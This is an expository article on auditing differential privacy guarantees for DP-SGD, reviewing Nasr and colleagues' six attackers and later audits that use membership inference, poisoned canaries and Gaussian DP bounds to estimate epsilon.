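# Differential privacy auditing at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy

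## How can an attack test a claim of differential privacy?

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much the output of an algorithm can reveal about any one record in its input. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. The US Census Bureau applied it to the 2020 census, and Apple and Google use it when they learn from their users' data. A machine learning model may memorise some of its training examples, such as medical images or private emails, and someone with access to the model could extract them, or at least tell that they were in the training data. A differentially private training algorithm adds enough random noise that the resulting model would look much the same with or without any one example.

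A differential privacy guarantee includes a number, epsilon, which comes from a proof. To test it, an auditor attacks the algorithm many times, counts the successes, and works out how large epsilon must be for an attack to succeed that often. If the result exceeds the claimed epsilon, the claim is false. If it comes close, nobody can improve the proof much without new assumptions. In *Adversary Instantiation*, a central paper on the subject from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) audited the most common method for training neural networks with differential privacy.

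### The guarantee as a guessing game

Take an algorithm M that uses randomness, and two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D and D′ can swap places, so the limit applies in both directions. When epsilon and delta are both 0, the record has no effect on the output. At epsilon = 1, including the record can make an outcome up to 2.7 times as likely, and at epsilon = 4, up to 55 times. At epsilon = 10, the factor is about 22,000. Jayaraman and Evans (2019) point out in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* that an output with probability 0.0001 without the record could then have probability 0.9999 with it. Delta is a small allowance for failure, normally well below one divided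 by the number of records.

An attack can test a claim of differential privacy because the definition is equivalent to a limit on how often an attacker can win a guessing game, although no experiment can check every pair of datasets and every set of outputs. In the version that Nasr and colleagues use, the attacker has two parts, a crafter and a distinguisher. The crafter chooses D and D′. A trainer outside the attacker's control picks one of the two at random and trains a model on it. The distinguisher, who knows both datasets, examines the result and guesses which one the trainer used. If the claim is true and delta is negligible, no distinguisher can be right more than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, whatever the crafter chose. That limit is 73% at epsilon = 1 and 98% at epsilon = 4.

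How hard the game is in practice depends on the threat model, meaning what the attacker may see and change. The definition of differential privacy doesn't specify a threat model, but the proof for a particular algorithm usually does, sometimes with unrealistic assumptions about the attacker.

### What the proof for DP-SGD takes for granted

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm draws a small batch of examples, computes for each one the gradient (the direction in parameter space that most increases the model's error on that example), and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out a private version, DP-SGD, that is now standard. One step draws a random batch and computes each example's gradient g separately. It clips any gradient longer than a threshold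 C down to length C, averages the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and updates the parameters θ:

θ_new = θ − η · (1/L) · [ Σ g · min(1, C/‖g‖) + N(0, σ²C²I) ]

Here η is the learning rate, L is the expected batch size, and σ sets the amount of noise. Clipping gives no guarantee by itself, but it ensures that one example can move the sum by at most C, so the noise only has to cover a change of that size. Otherwise, one example with a large enough gradient could move the sum further than any fixed amount of noise could hide.

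The privacy proof starts from a single step, where the mathematics of adding Gaussian noise to a bounded quantity is well understood. Training takes thousands of steps, each starting from the parameters that the last one produced, so the proof then uses composition to combine their privacy losses. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) defines composition as an experiment in which an attacker receives the output of every step and may choose the next pair of datasets based on what came before. In DP-SGD, the outputs of the steps are the intermediate models, so the resulting epsilon bounds what someone could learn from all of them. The bound also holds for someone who sees only the final model, since that person has strictly less information, but it may be far too pessimistic in that case.

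Abadi and colleagues considered the more natural approach of analysing the final model directly. They gave it up because in general nobody has a useful, tight description of how the final parameters depend on the training data, and noise chosen for the worst case would make the model useless. Nasr and colleagues note that a direct analysis exists for convex models, a simpler class, and gives a substantially stronger guarantee, but they knew of no comparable analysis for deep networks.

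Accounting alone can change epsilon substantially. Abadi and colleagues give the example of 10,000 steps with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The best general composition theorem of the time gave an epsilon of about 9.34, while their own method of tracking privacy loss gave about 1.26. The noise and the actual leakage are the same in both cases. A published epsilon therefore depends partly on how good the available proof is, and a practitioner might reasonably hope that a better proof will lower it. An attack can test that hope by giving a lower bound on epsilon, which no better proof can go below.

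### From error rates to epsilon

The distinguisher can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a guess of D′ when the trainer used D, and a false negative is a guess of D when the trainer used D′. Write FP and FN for their rates, and let S be the set of outputs that lead to the guess D′. Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is FP, and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is 1 − FN. Putting these into the definition, with D′ on the left-hand side, gives 1 − FN ≤ e^ε FP + δ. The same argument for the outputs outside S, with D on the left, gives 1 − FP ≤ e^ε FN + δ. Rearranged:

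FP + e^ε FN ≥ 1 − δ  and  FN + e^ε FP ≥ 1 − δ

In words, the two error rates cannot both be small. (Flipping a coin, with both rates at one half, satisfies the conditions at any epsilon, as it should.) Kairouz and colleagues show that the implication also runs backwards: if the conditions hold for every neighbouring pair and every S, the algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private. The game therefore captures the whole definition. Solving for epsilon gives the formula at the centre of most audits of DP-SGD:

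ε ≥ max{ ln[(1 − δ − FP)/FN], ln[(1 − δ − FN)/FP] }

The auditor doesn't know the true error rates, only the number of errors in a finite number of runs. Auditors usually handle this with the Clopper-Pearson method, a 1934 technique for putting confidence limits on a proportion. For a given number of errors, the upper limit is the true rate at which the probability of seeing that many errors or fewer equals a chosen small value, here 2.5%. Both logarithms shrink as the error rates grow, so the auditor inserts the upper limit for each rate to get the empirical lower bound. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the algorithm's epsilon is at least that large. The method assumes only that the runs are independent, and nothing about the model.

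The number of runs matters more than one might expect. Suppose an attack never errs, with 1,000 runs behind each error rate. A true error rate of 0.37% would still produce such a clean record one time in 40, so both upper limits are 0.0037, and the bound is ln(0.9963/0.0037) = 5.60. The algorithm might have no privacy whatsoever, and this experiment could certify nothing higher. Ten times as many runs would raise the ceiling by only about 2.3, and certifying epsilon = 10 would take a flawless attack and some 81,000 runs for each rate. (Some later audits get more out of the same runs by converting through Gaussian differential privacy, a form of the guarantee with a single parameter.)

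An attack can reveal privacy loss even when its overall accuracy is close to chance. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues trained models at epsilon = 4 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and used the weakest of their six attackers, which can only query the finished model. Its true positive rate was 0.017 and its false positive rate was 0.002. It almost always guesses that the example was absent, so its overall accuracy is below 51%. But when it does claim that the example was present, the claim is 8.5 times as likely to come from a run that included the example. Epsilon limits the logarithm of ratios like this one, which here is about 2.1. An attacker that rarely claims an example was present, but is seldom wrong when it does, can therefore reveal more than one with higher overall accuracy.

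The certified bound from the same experiment is 0.31. If each rate comes from 1,000 runs, those percentages amount to 17 correct claims and 2 false alarms. Counts that small are compatible with a true positive rate as low as 0.0099 and a false positive rate as high as 0.0072, a ratio of only about 1.4. The auditor can therefore defend only 0.31, even though the best estimate of what this attack achieves is 2.1. The same rates over 10,000 runs each would give a certified bound of roughly 1.5, but the membership inference experiments had already taken 3,000 GPU-hours, and no number of runs would raise what this attack achieves from 2.1 to 4.

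The remaining gap is harder to interpret. Nasr and colleagues suggest that either DP-SGD protects its training data much better than anyone has proved, or the attack was poor and a better one would have won more often. An auditor can't tell which from the error counts. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy*, give the extreme case of an algorithm that outputs 1 with probability e⁻⁹, about once in 8,100 runs, if its input is one particular value, and otherwise always outputs 0. With delta at 0, no epsilon makes this algorithm differentially private, but an auditor could easily run it a thousand times and never see a 1. In a less extreme example, for DP-SGD itself, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, measured an epsilon of 7.21 against a claimed 10, without access to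 the model's internals, after choosing its starting parameters to suit the attack.

An audit can therefore provide stronger evidence against a privacy claim than for it. A lower bound above the claimed epsilon refutes the claim, at the stated confidence, and usually points to a bug. A lower bound below the claimed epsilon is consistent with the claim but does little to confirm it. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) write in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* that when an audit finds no violation, developers can be assured of the guarantee at the chosen level of confidence. This seems too generous, because the confidence level accounts only for sampling error, not for attacks the auditor never tried. The assurance would be justified if the audit also met their further requirement that its estimate come close to the true epsilon.

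### How attacks became measuring tools

Membership inference, the attack in the CIFAR-10 example, began as a demonstration of harm. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), presented at the symposium in 2017, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues asked whether someone who can only query a model can tell that a given record was in its training data. They trained "shadow" models to imitate the target, using data whose membership they knew, and then trained a classifier to distinguish a model's outputs on records in its training data from its outputs on other records. Against models trained on 10,000 retail transaction records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for Google's commercial service and 74% for Amazon's. It was above 70% on Texas hospital discharge records, where membership alone can be sensitive. The experiments involved no epsilon to compare these results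 with.

Ding and colleagues did start from a claimed epsilon, but for much simpler algorithms. They were concerned that many published algorithms, including some by experts, violate the privacy claimed for them. Their tool runs an algorithm many times on two small neighbouring inputs, such as the counts [1, 1, 1, 1, 1] and [2, 1, 1, 1, 1], searches for a set of outputs that comes up too often on one of them, and tests that set statistically. The test uses fresh runs because choosing the set with the strongest evidence of a violation and testing it on the same data would overstate the leakage. The tool rejected the incorrect algorithms within seconds and supplied a counterexample for each. It relied on large numbers of fast runs, which training a neural network does not allow, and it addressed only guarantees with delta equal to 0.

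Jayaraman and Evans compared the leakage that attacks found in machine learning models with the limit guaranteed by differential privacy. They trained logistic regression models and small neural networks at values of epsilon from 0.01 to 1,000 and measured leakage as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, over 10,000 members of the training set and 10,000 non-members. For logistic regression on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, leakage reached only about 0.08 at epsilon = 1,000. They called the gap between this and the theoretical limit "huge". At smaller values of epsilon, part of the gap comes from the limit they used, e^ε − 1, which passes 1 (the largest leakage possible on this scale) once epsilon exceeds 0.69. The error-rate conditions above give a tighter limit, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), or 0.46 at epsilon = 1. At epsilon = 1,000 the tighter limit is also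 about 1, so the large gap remains.

As a control, Jayaraman and Evans ran the attack on the same kind of logistic regression trained without privacy noise. Of the records the attack flagged as members, 56% were members, where chance would give 50%. The noise could therefore hardly explain the low leakage, as they themselves concluded. They also warned that experiments of this kind show only a lower bound on leakage. Their results were averages over ordinary records, whereas differential privacy is a guarantee about the worst case.

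Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, looked for the worst case by planting their own records in the data, a technique known as data poisoning, rather than testing records already there. The standard version stamps a small white square on some images and gives them a wrong label. It performed poorly on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, yielding a lower bound on epsilon of at most 0.11 even with clipping on and the noise off, where the provable epsilon is infinite. Such attacks depend on large gradients, which clipping removes.

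Their replacement, ClipBKD, is designed to produce gradients that stand out even when they are small. It finds the direction in which the training data vary least, places a point along it at about the same scale as the other data, and gives that point the label with the lowest probability under the model. The auditor then replaces k records in the dataset with copies of this point, with k between 1 and 8. Changing k records can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^(kε), so the auditor divides the final estimate by k. For each setting, Jagielski and colleagues trained 500 models on the clean data and 500 on the poisoned data to choose a threshold for telling them apart, then ran another 500 trials to estimate the error rates. At their 99% confidence level, a perfect score would certify that ε is at least 4.54.

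On Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, with a two-layer network and a provable epsilon of 4, ClipBKD gave a lower bound of 0.46, compared with 0.04 for membership inference. Across all the datasets and models tested, ClipBKD improved on membership inference by a factor of 2.5 to 1,500, and most of its bounds were within a factor of about 12 of the provable epsilon. The bound also depended heavily on the parameters at the start of training. For one network on Fashion-MNIST at epsilon = 4, it was 0.89 when every run began from the same parameters and 0.08 when they were random, as is usual. The proof holds for any fixed starting parameters, so the provable epsilon is no lower when they are random.

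Jagielski and colleagues compared auditing to cryptanalysis, the practice of attacking ciphers to learn how far to trust them. They didn't think experiments could ever establish the exact privacy of an algorithm, since nobody can anticipate all future attacks, but they thought their bounds limited how much the proofs could still improve. Earlier refinements of the proof had cut the provable epsilon by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with the naive analysis. Attacks were already within a factor of about 10 of the provable epsilon, so another 1,000-fold improvement was impossible.

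On Purchase-100, the proof's upper bound on privacy loss was still almost nine times the loss the attack had demonstrated. The attack may have been too weak, or the bound too loose. This attacker could only plant training examples and inspect the finished model, while the proof also covers an attacker who watches every training step and tampers with the gradients directly. Nasr and colleagues built a series of six attackers, adding these powers one at a time.

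## What did Nasr et al. find when they built the attacker that the proof assumes?

Before 2021, many researchers assumed that DP-SGD protects training data much better than anyone had proved. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues trained language models at epsilon = 100,000, where the guarantee rules out almost nothing, and argued that this might still be safe in practice. Nasr, Carlini and three co-authors tested that assumption in *Adversary Instantiation*.

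Some of the powers that Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers come from the definition of differential privacy, which covers every possible dataset, however contrived. Others, such as seeing every intermediate model or choosing gradients directly, come only from the proof for DP-SGD. If a power in this second group helps the attacker a lot, researchers should try to exclude it in a future proof.

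The experiments used small neural networks and three datasets: MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (50,000 photographs) and Purchase (18,000 customers' shopping records, each showing which of 600 products the customer bought). Delta was 10⁻⁵, and epsilon was 1, 2, 4 or 10. The models reached accuracies of 95% to 98.5% on MNIST and 53% to 59% on CIFAR-10. On Purchase, accuracy was 37% at epsilon = 1 but at least 82% at the higher epsilons.

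Nasr and colleagues ran most experiments 1,000 times. The first experiment took about five days on their 24 GPUs. With 1,000 runs, the empirical epsilon can't exceed 5.60, so a large gap at epsilon = 10 was inevitable. They also tried four noise levels in each experiment and kept the one with the best empirical epsilon. This probably inflates the results a little, since the 95% confidence level applies to a single test, not to the best of four.

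### The six attackers

The table lists the attackers from weakest to strongest, with the results that Nasr and colleagues give in their text.

| Attacker | What it sees | What it inserts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | The final model's outputs | One random example | 0.31 at epsilon = 4 on CIFAR-10; close to chance on MNIST |
| Static poisoned input | The final model | One crafted example | Higher than API access on all three datasets |
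| Intermediate models | The model after every step | The same crafted example | 0.25 at epsilon = 2 on Purchase |
| Adaptive poisoned input | The model after every step | A new crafted example at each step | 0.37 at epsilon = 2 on Purchase |
| Malicious gradient | The model after every step | A crafted gradient | About 0.3 at epsilon = 1 |
| Malicious dataset | In effect, the noisy gradient of every step | A crafted gradient, in a dataset that is also crafted | 3.6 at epsilon = 4 |

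The API attacker can query a model as a company's customer would. Its crafter adds one random example to an ordinary dataset. Its distinguisher measures the finished model's loss on that example (how wrong the model is about it) and guesses that the example was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold. On MNIST, this attacker did barely better than chance. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the digits look so alike that adding one more makes little difference to the model.

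The static attacker replaces the random example with a poisoned one, an idea from Jagielski and colleagues. The crafter trains shadow models with the same settings as the real trainer, takes a random example, and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the shadow models' average loss. The adjusted example should have a high loss on a model that never trained on it and a lower loss on one that did, so the loss separates the two cases more clearly. The lower bounds rose to very roughly a tenth of the theoretical epsilon.

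Next, the attacker sees the model after every training step. The distinguisher computes each model's loss on the poisoned example and compares either the average or the maximum with a threshold. The maximum worked better up to epsilon = 2, and the average worked better above that. The bounds improved only slightly, and Nasr and colleagues concluded that the final model leaks almost as much as the whole sequence. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because reducing the sequence to one average or maximum loss discards most of the information in it. An attacker can instead subtract each model from the next to recover the noisy gradient of every step, which is what the proof assumes the attacker has.

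The proof also allows the two datasets to change from one step to the next, and the adaptive attacker uses this. It crafts a poisoned example as before, but keeps it out of the training data and uses it only as a query. Before each step, the crafter starts from a blank input, simulates one step of training on it, and measures the simulated model's loss on the query. It then adjusts the input to strengthen the effect on that loss, and repeats this several times. (The crafter lowers the loss in the paper's prose and raises it in the pseudocode, but either would help to separate the two cases.) On Purchase at epsilon = 2, the lower bound rose from 0.25 to 0.37. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) later came much closer to the theoretical epsilon with an attacker that also saw every update and could insert only examples. Their distinguisher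 compared each noisy update with the canary's gradient.

Differences as small as 0.12 could easily be due to chance. One fewer false alarm would have raised the API attack's result on CIFAR-10 from 0.31 to 0.58, and one more would have lowered it to 0.12. The overall ordering of the attackers is more credible than any single difference, because the poisoned example did better than the random one on all three datasets, and the gradient attack consistently did better than the adaptive one.

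### Writing the gradient by hand

The proof for DP-SGD doesn't require a gradient to come from an example, so the gradient attacker makes up its own. Such an attack is realistic in federated learning, where participants train a shared model by sending in gradients they compute on their own devices.

The attack hides a watermark in the parts of the network that training changes least:

1. During the first steps of training, the crafter adds up how far each parameter moves and picks the 2n parameters that move the least.
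2. It builds a gradient that is zero everywhere except at those parameters, where the values alternate between +C/√(2n) and −C/√(2n). C is the clipping threshold.
3. If the trainer is using D′, the trainer adds this gradient to each batch with probability q, the sampling rate.
4. The distinguisher, which has seen the same intermediate models, finds the same 2n parameters. For each later update, it adds up their changes, flipping every second sign so that the watermark's values reinforce each other.
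5. It calculates how likely each total would be with the watermark present, multiplies these likelihoods over all the steps, and guesses D′ if the product is above a threshold.

The size C/√(2n) makes the length of the whole gradient √(2n · C²/2n) = C, the most that clipping leaves untouched. Suppose that the ordinary examples contribute nothing at the chosen parameters, and undo the scaling by the learning rate and batch size. Without the watermark, the distinguisher's total is then pure Gaussian noise with mean zero. The noise on each parameter has standard deviation σC, so the total over 2n parameters has standard deviation σC√(2n). The watermark moves the mean to 2n · C/√(2n) = C√(2n). Dividing the shift by the standard deviation gives

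C√(2n) / (σC√(2n)) = 1/σ

The number of parameters cancels out, so spreading the watermark over many of them doesn't weaken the attack. The separation of 1/σ equals the proof's worst case, in which the batch includes an example whose gradient has length C, so the attack can in principle reveal as much as the proof allows.

In practice, the ordinary examples move even the least affected parameters slightly, by an amount that depends on which examples are in the batch. This acts as additional noise that the proof doesn't count. At epsilon = 1, the attack certified a lower bound of about 0.3, and the gap widened at larger values. Nasr and colleagues call the result at epsilon = 1 "almost tight", which is hard to reconcile with a lower bound below a third of the theoretical value.

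### Silencing the other examples

The dataset attacker uses the same watermark but removes the interference. Its crafter draws random inputs and labels them with the untrained network's own outputs. Since the network already agrees perfectly with these labels, it has nothing to learn from them, and their gradients are zero. (With the usual cross-entropy loss they are exactly zero if the labels are the network's full output probabilities.)

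That works for only one step. DP-SGD adds noise to the parameters, after which the network no longer agrees with its old labels and the gradients return. Nasr and colleagues therefore set the learning rate to zero, so the parameters never change. For the attacker, this is equivalent to a dataset that is empty except for the canary, which is how Nasr, Hayes and colleagues later describe it. They don't mention that if the learning rate is exactly zero, all the intermediate models are identical and comparing them would reveal nothing. The distinguisher must therefore be reading the noisy gradients themselves. The proof permits this because it treats the noisy gradient as the output of each step, and anyone could compute the new parameters from it.

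Nobody would train a model this way, but the guarantee has to hold even for a dataset like this one. The proof holds at any learning rate because the trainer adds the noise before multiplying by the learning rate. Some older definitions of privacy depended on the data. Under k-anonymity, roughly speaking, a record counts as private if at least k records are similar to it, and researchers found attacks on such definitions for data with many attributes. A guarantee for all datasets has to cover some absurd ones, but it avoids the need to decide which datasets are normal.

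When Nasr et al. ran the dataset attack a million times instead of 1,000, they certified a lower bound of 3.6 at epsilon = 4. A better proof under the same assumptions could therefore lower epsilon by at most 10%.

### Can better proofs still lower epsilon?

Better analysis had kept lowering the epsilon of an unchanged algorithm, and Nasr and colleagues conclude that this era of "free privacy" is over. To get a smaller epsilon, theorists will have to change the algorithm or assume a weaker attacker.

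The conclusion is sound, but Nasr et al. concede that theory already implied it. For a single step, the analysis of Gaussian noise is exact. They accounted for privacy with Rényi differential privacy, a variant that makes many steps easier to combine. In this variant, the analyses of random batches and of composition are also tight, and the conversion back to epsilon and delta is tight up to a constant factor. The dataset attack mainly served to check the method. If the strongest attacker had fallen well short of the theoretical epsilon, low results from the weaker ones would have meant little.

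The attack passed that check, but only the watermark and the distinguisher that looks for it were tested. The first four attackers all rely on the loss, and no experiment shows that a loss-based distinguisher comes close to the limit in any setting, so their low results could still be due to weak attacks.

Nasr and colleagues also advise theorists on which new assumptions to try. They expect little from assuming a natural dataset, because the malicious dataset was "only marginally more effective" than real ones such as CIFAR-10. They are more hopeful about assuming that attackers can insert examples but not gradients. The first piece of advice conflicts with their results section, where they write that removing the interference from other examples "tightens the lower bound significantly", and that a proof that accounts for this interference might give substantially better guarantees. In the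 appendix, however, they describe the gradient attack as close to the theoretical bounds.

Their numbers fit the word "significantly" much better. The gradient attack reached about 30% of the theoretical value at epsilon = 1, and the gap widened as epsilon increased, while the dataset attack reached 90% at epsilon = 4. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, a team that includes two of the original authors, also describe the gap on ordinary datasets as noticeable. They report a result below 1 for the gradient attack on CIFAR-10 at a theoretical epsilon of 8, which was not among the four values in the original experiments.

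The dataset attack also had 1,000 times as many runs, so the whole improvement can't be credited to the dataset. For a single release of a number with Gaussian noise, calibrated to epsilon = 4 and delta = 10⁻⁵, an auditor with the best possible distinguisher would typically certify an epsilon of only about 1.3 with 1,000 runs behind each error rate, but about 3.1 with a million. DP-SGD has many steps and random batches, so these figures don't carry over exactly, but the additional runs could explain much of the difference between the two attacks. Separating the two effects would require running both attacks equally often or using a statistical method that needs fewer runs.

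Testing assumptions one at a time also has a problem. The most obvious new assumption, that the attacker sees only the final model, can't improve the guarantee by itself. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) describes a specially built model and dataset that use the parameters as noisy storage for all the earlier steps. The final model then reveals as much as the full sequence of models would, and the attack matches the standard bound. A better proof would also have to restrict the model or the data, so assumptions about natural data look more useful than Nasr and colleagues suggest.

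### Is a large epsilon safe in practice?

Nasr and colleagues say their work refutes, in general, the hope that a model with a very large epsilon will leak only a negligible amount. They showed that an attacker who controls everything can make DP-SGD leak nearly as much as its proof allows, at values of epsilon up to 10. The qualifier "in general" matters because they did not measure what a model trained at epsilon = 100,000 on ordinary data would leak to an ordinary customer.

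Nasr et al. also go too far in using federated learning as their example of an attacker with full powers. Participants can alter gradients and see the intermediate models, but they can't normally choose everyone else's data or set the learning rate to zero. Such participants correspond to the gradient attacker, whose results in these experiments were well below the theoretical epsilon.

Practitioners have some control over which attacker they face. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, describe threat models by what the attacker can see (every step or only the final model) and what it can insert (examples or gradients). They point out that if the trainer computes all the gradients and publishes no intermediate models, the attacker can only insert examples and study the final model. This corresponds to the API access and static poisoned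 input attackers, which had the weakest results of the six.

A practitioner still shouldn't read those results as the true leakage. Nasr and colleagues warn that stronger attackers may succeed more often, and this has happened. Annamalai and De Cristofaro used access to the final model's outputs and chose the starting parameters freely. They measured an epsilon of 6.48 on the full MNIST dataset and 4.96 on CIFAR-10, against a theoretical value of 10.

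## Which of the paper's conclusions have later audits confirmed or changed?

Later audits have produced lower bounds close to the theoretical epsilon on ordinary training data, while the 2021 paper did so only on an artificial dataset. They have also produced much higher lower bounds than the 2021 attacks when using only the final model. However, many of these audits, and possibly the 2021 paper, contain a statistical error that inflates their lower bounds.

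### Is an artificial dataset necessary?

The malicious dataset attack worked by giving all the other examples a gradient of zero. In 2023, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues measured an epsilon close to the theoretical value on CIFAR-10 without altering the other examples, partly by changing how they converted error rates into epsilon.

The standard conversion assumes nothing about the algorithm, so it is safe but uses more runs than necessary. With delta at 10⁻⁵, epsilon depends on outcomes that may occur once in 100,000 runs, and the auditor has to observe them directly. But DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, so an auditor who takes this into account can use the common outcomes to estimate how often the rare ones occur.

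Gaussian differential privacy uses this fact. An algorithm satisfies it with parameter μ if telling D from D′ is at least as hard as telling a draw from N(0, 1) from a draw from N(μ, 1). The best test for the two Gaussians guesses the second one whenever the draw exceeds some threshold t. Its false positive rate is 1 − Φ(t) and its false negative rate is Φ(t − μ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. So t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FP) and t − μ = Φ⁻¹(FN), and subtracting one from the other gives μ. The auditor inserts the upper Clopper-Pearson limits for the two error rates to get the lower bound:

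μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FP_upper) − Φ⁻¹(FN_upper)

To turn this into an epsilon, the auditor fixes delta and solves

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian noise algorithm with epsilon = 1, where an attack with a false positive rate of 0.23 and a false negative rate of 0.69 is close to the best possible. The standard formula gives an epsilon of 0.3 for this attack, even with unlimited runs, while the Gaussian formula gives μ = 0.24, or an epsilon of about 0.9. The difference is much larger for strong attacks. With a flawless attack and 1,000 runs for each error rate, the standard formula can certify an epsilon of at most 5.60, compared with about 36 for the Gaussian formula. On the worst-case dataset from 2021, the Gaussian formula gave a tight estimate with 1,000 observations, while the standard formula needed 100 million.

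An epsilon of 36 from 2,000 runs is an extrapolation that is valid only if the algorithm's error rates follow the Gaussian curve. They do for a single noisy step that always includes the canary. For complete training runs, Modi and colleagues count the method among the heuristics that can inflate an audit's result, although they use it themselves.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues also got many more observations from each run. Their canary is a gradient with the value C at one parameter and zero everywhere else. At every step, the trainer computes the noisy sum of gradients twice, once with the canary and once without, and the auditor multiplies each sum by the canary. A run of 2,500 steps yields 5,000 observations, where earlier audits got one, and the audit takes about as much computation as two ordinary training runs. The auditor then combines the steps using the composition theorem, by which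 T steps have parameter μ√T if one step has parameter μ. With random batches the arithmetic is harder, so they use a numerical method. Because the auditor calculates the total leakage from single steps, the audit can miss bugs that involve more than one step, such as a biased way of drawing batches.

On CIFAR-10, this audit certified an epsilon of 3.40 when the theoretical epsilon was 4, and 5.80 when it was 8. With the standard formula, the same attack certified 1.37 and 3.63. The 2021 gradient attack had certified less than 1 at a theoretical epsilon of 8, so the new attack and the new formula both helped. At a theoretical epsilon of 4, the results were similar on Purchase (3.54) and on images made of random pixels (3.14). The artificial dataset was therefore unnecessary, although the attacker still sees every update and writes its own gradient.

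Nasr, Hayes and colleagues also tested an attacker who saw every update but could insert only training examples. The bounds were nearly tight up to an epsilon of about 10 for a wide residual network, a standard image classifier, but were much lower for a simpler convolutional network. A proof that assumed only that the attacker was limited to inserting examples would therefore do little to improve the privacy guarantee for the wide residual network.

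### How much does the final model reveal?

In 2023, attacks that used only the final model still gave weak lower bounds. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues trained 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and got a lower bound of about 1.6 at epsilon = 8 on CIFAR-10 and no useful bound on random images.

Annamalai and De Cristofaro raised audits' lower bounds on epsilon by choosing the starting parameters. They first trained a network without privacy on half of the data, then used its parameters as the starting point for DP-SGD on the other half. For each audit, they trained 100 models with a blank image as the canary and 100 without it, then compared the models' losses on that image. At epsilon = 10, using the pretrained parameters instead of random ones raised the lower bound from 3.41 to 6.48 on MNIST and from 0.69 to 4.96 on CIFAR-10. At epsilon = 1, the bound stayed below 0.1 on both,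 partly because 200 models are too few to confirm a small leak.

The attack works because a network that has already learned the task has little left to learn from ordinary examples. On MNIST, pre-training cut the average gradient length of those examples from 1.00 to 0.51, so the blank image stood out more. The malicious dataset had a stronger effect of this kind in 2021, but pre-training is more realistic, since many developers start from a model that someone else has published. When Annamalai and De Cristofaro fine-tuned only the last layer of a pre-trained network, that layer's starting parameters hardly mattered. At a theoretical epsilon of 10, they report estimates of epsilon of 9.19 for ordinary starting parameters and 9.33 for the worst case, although their introduction gives 7.69 and 8.30.

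These audits used the full dataset at every step, so every step included the canary. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) examined how much that matters. Their attacker sees only the final model but can insert gradients chosen before training starts. It inserts a gradient with the value C at one parameter, then checks how far that parameter moved after training. They trained 5,000 models per audit. When they inserted the canary at every step, the lower bound matched the theoretical epsilon on CIFAR-10.

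A short calculation explains the match. If we ignore the learning rate and batch size, the canary moves its parameter by TC over T steps, while the noise on that parameter builds up to a standard deviation of σC√T. The ratio is √T/σ, the same ratio that composition gives for an attacker who sees all T steps. Other examples barely affect this parameter because a large network spreads their gradients over many parameters. In a network with only 68 parameters, a randomly chosen parameter no longer gave a tight result, but the attacker could regain most of the lost tightness by simulating training and picking the parameter that moved least.

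When the canary was inserted only at every fifth or 25th step, the attack fell short of the theoretical epsilon because noise from the other steps still accumulated and helped hide the canary. The theoretical bound can't include this protection, because the canary might change later gradients in a way that preserves its trace. Cebere and colleagues built an artificial loss function that has this effect and matched the bound when batches were large relative to the noise. They couldn't match it with small batches, and they take this as strong evidence that hiding the intermediate models gives some real protection in that case. Ordinary training looks more like the small-batch case, since with batches of 128 from 50,000 images, an example is used about once every 390 steps.

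Modi and colleagues changed DP-SGD so that audits detect less privacy leakage. After each pass through the data, their version scores every example, for instance by the largest entry in its gradient, and drops the few highest-scoring examples in each class from the rest of training. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, it dropped 8% to 10% of the data in total.

The filter leaves the proven epsilon unchanged. Each score depends only on the example itself and the current model, which is already private. Suppose two datasets differ by one record and the filter removes the k highest-scoring records from each. If the extra record is removed, the filter removes one more shared record from the smaller dataset than from the larger one. Otherwise, it removes the same k records from both. In either case the filtered datasets still differ by one record, so the usual composition argument applies.

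At a theoretical epsilon of 10, the ClipBKD canary gave a lower bound of 3.46 on MNIST without the filter and 0 with it. On CIFAR-10, the bound fell from 2.93 to 0. Accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point on both datasets. With the filter, mislabelled images on MNIST still gave a lower bound of 0.69. The measured epsilon rose slightly in a few settings, perhaps by chance.

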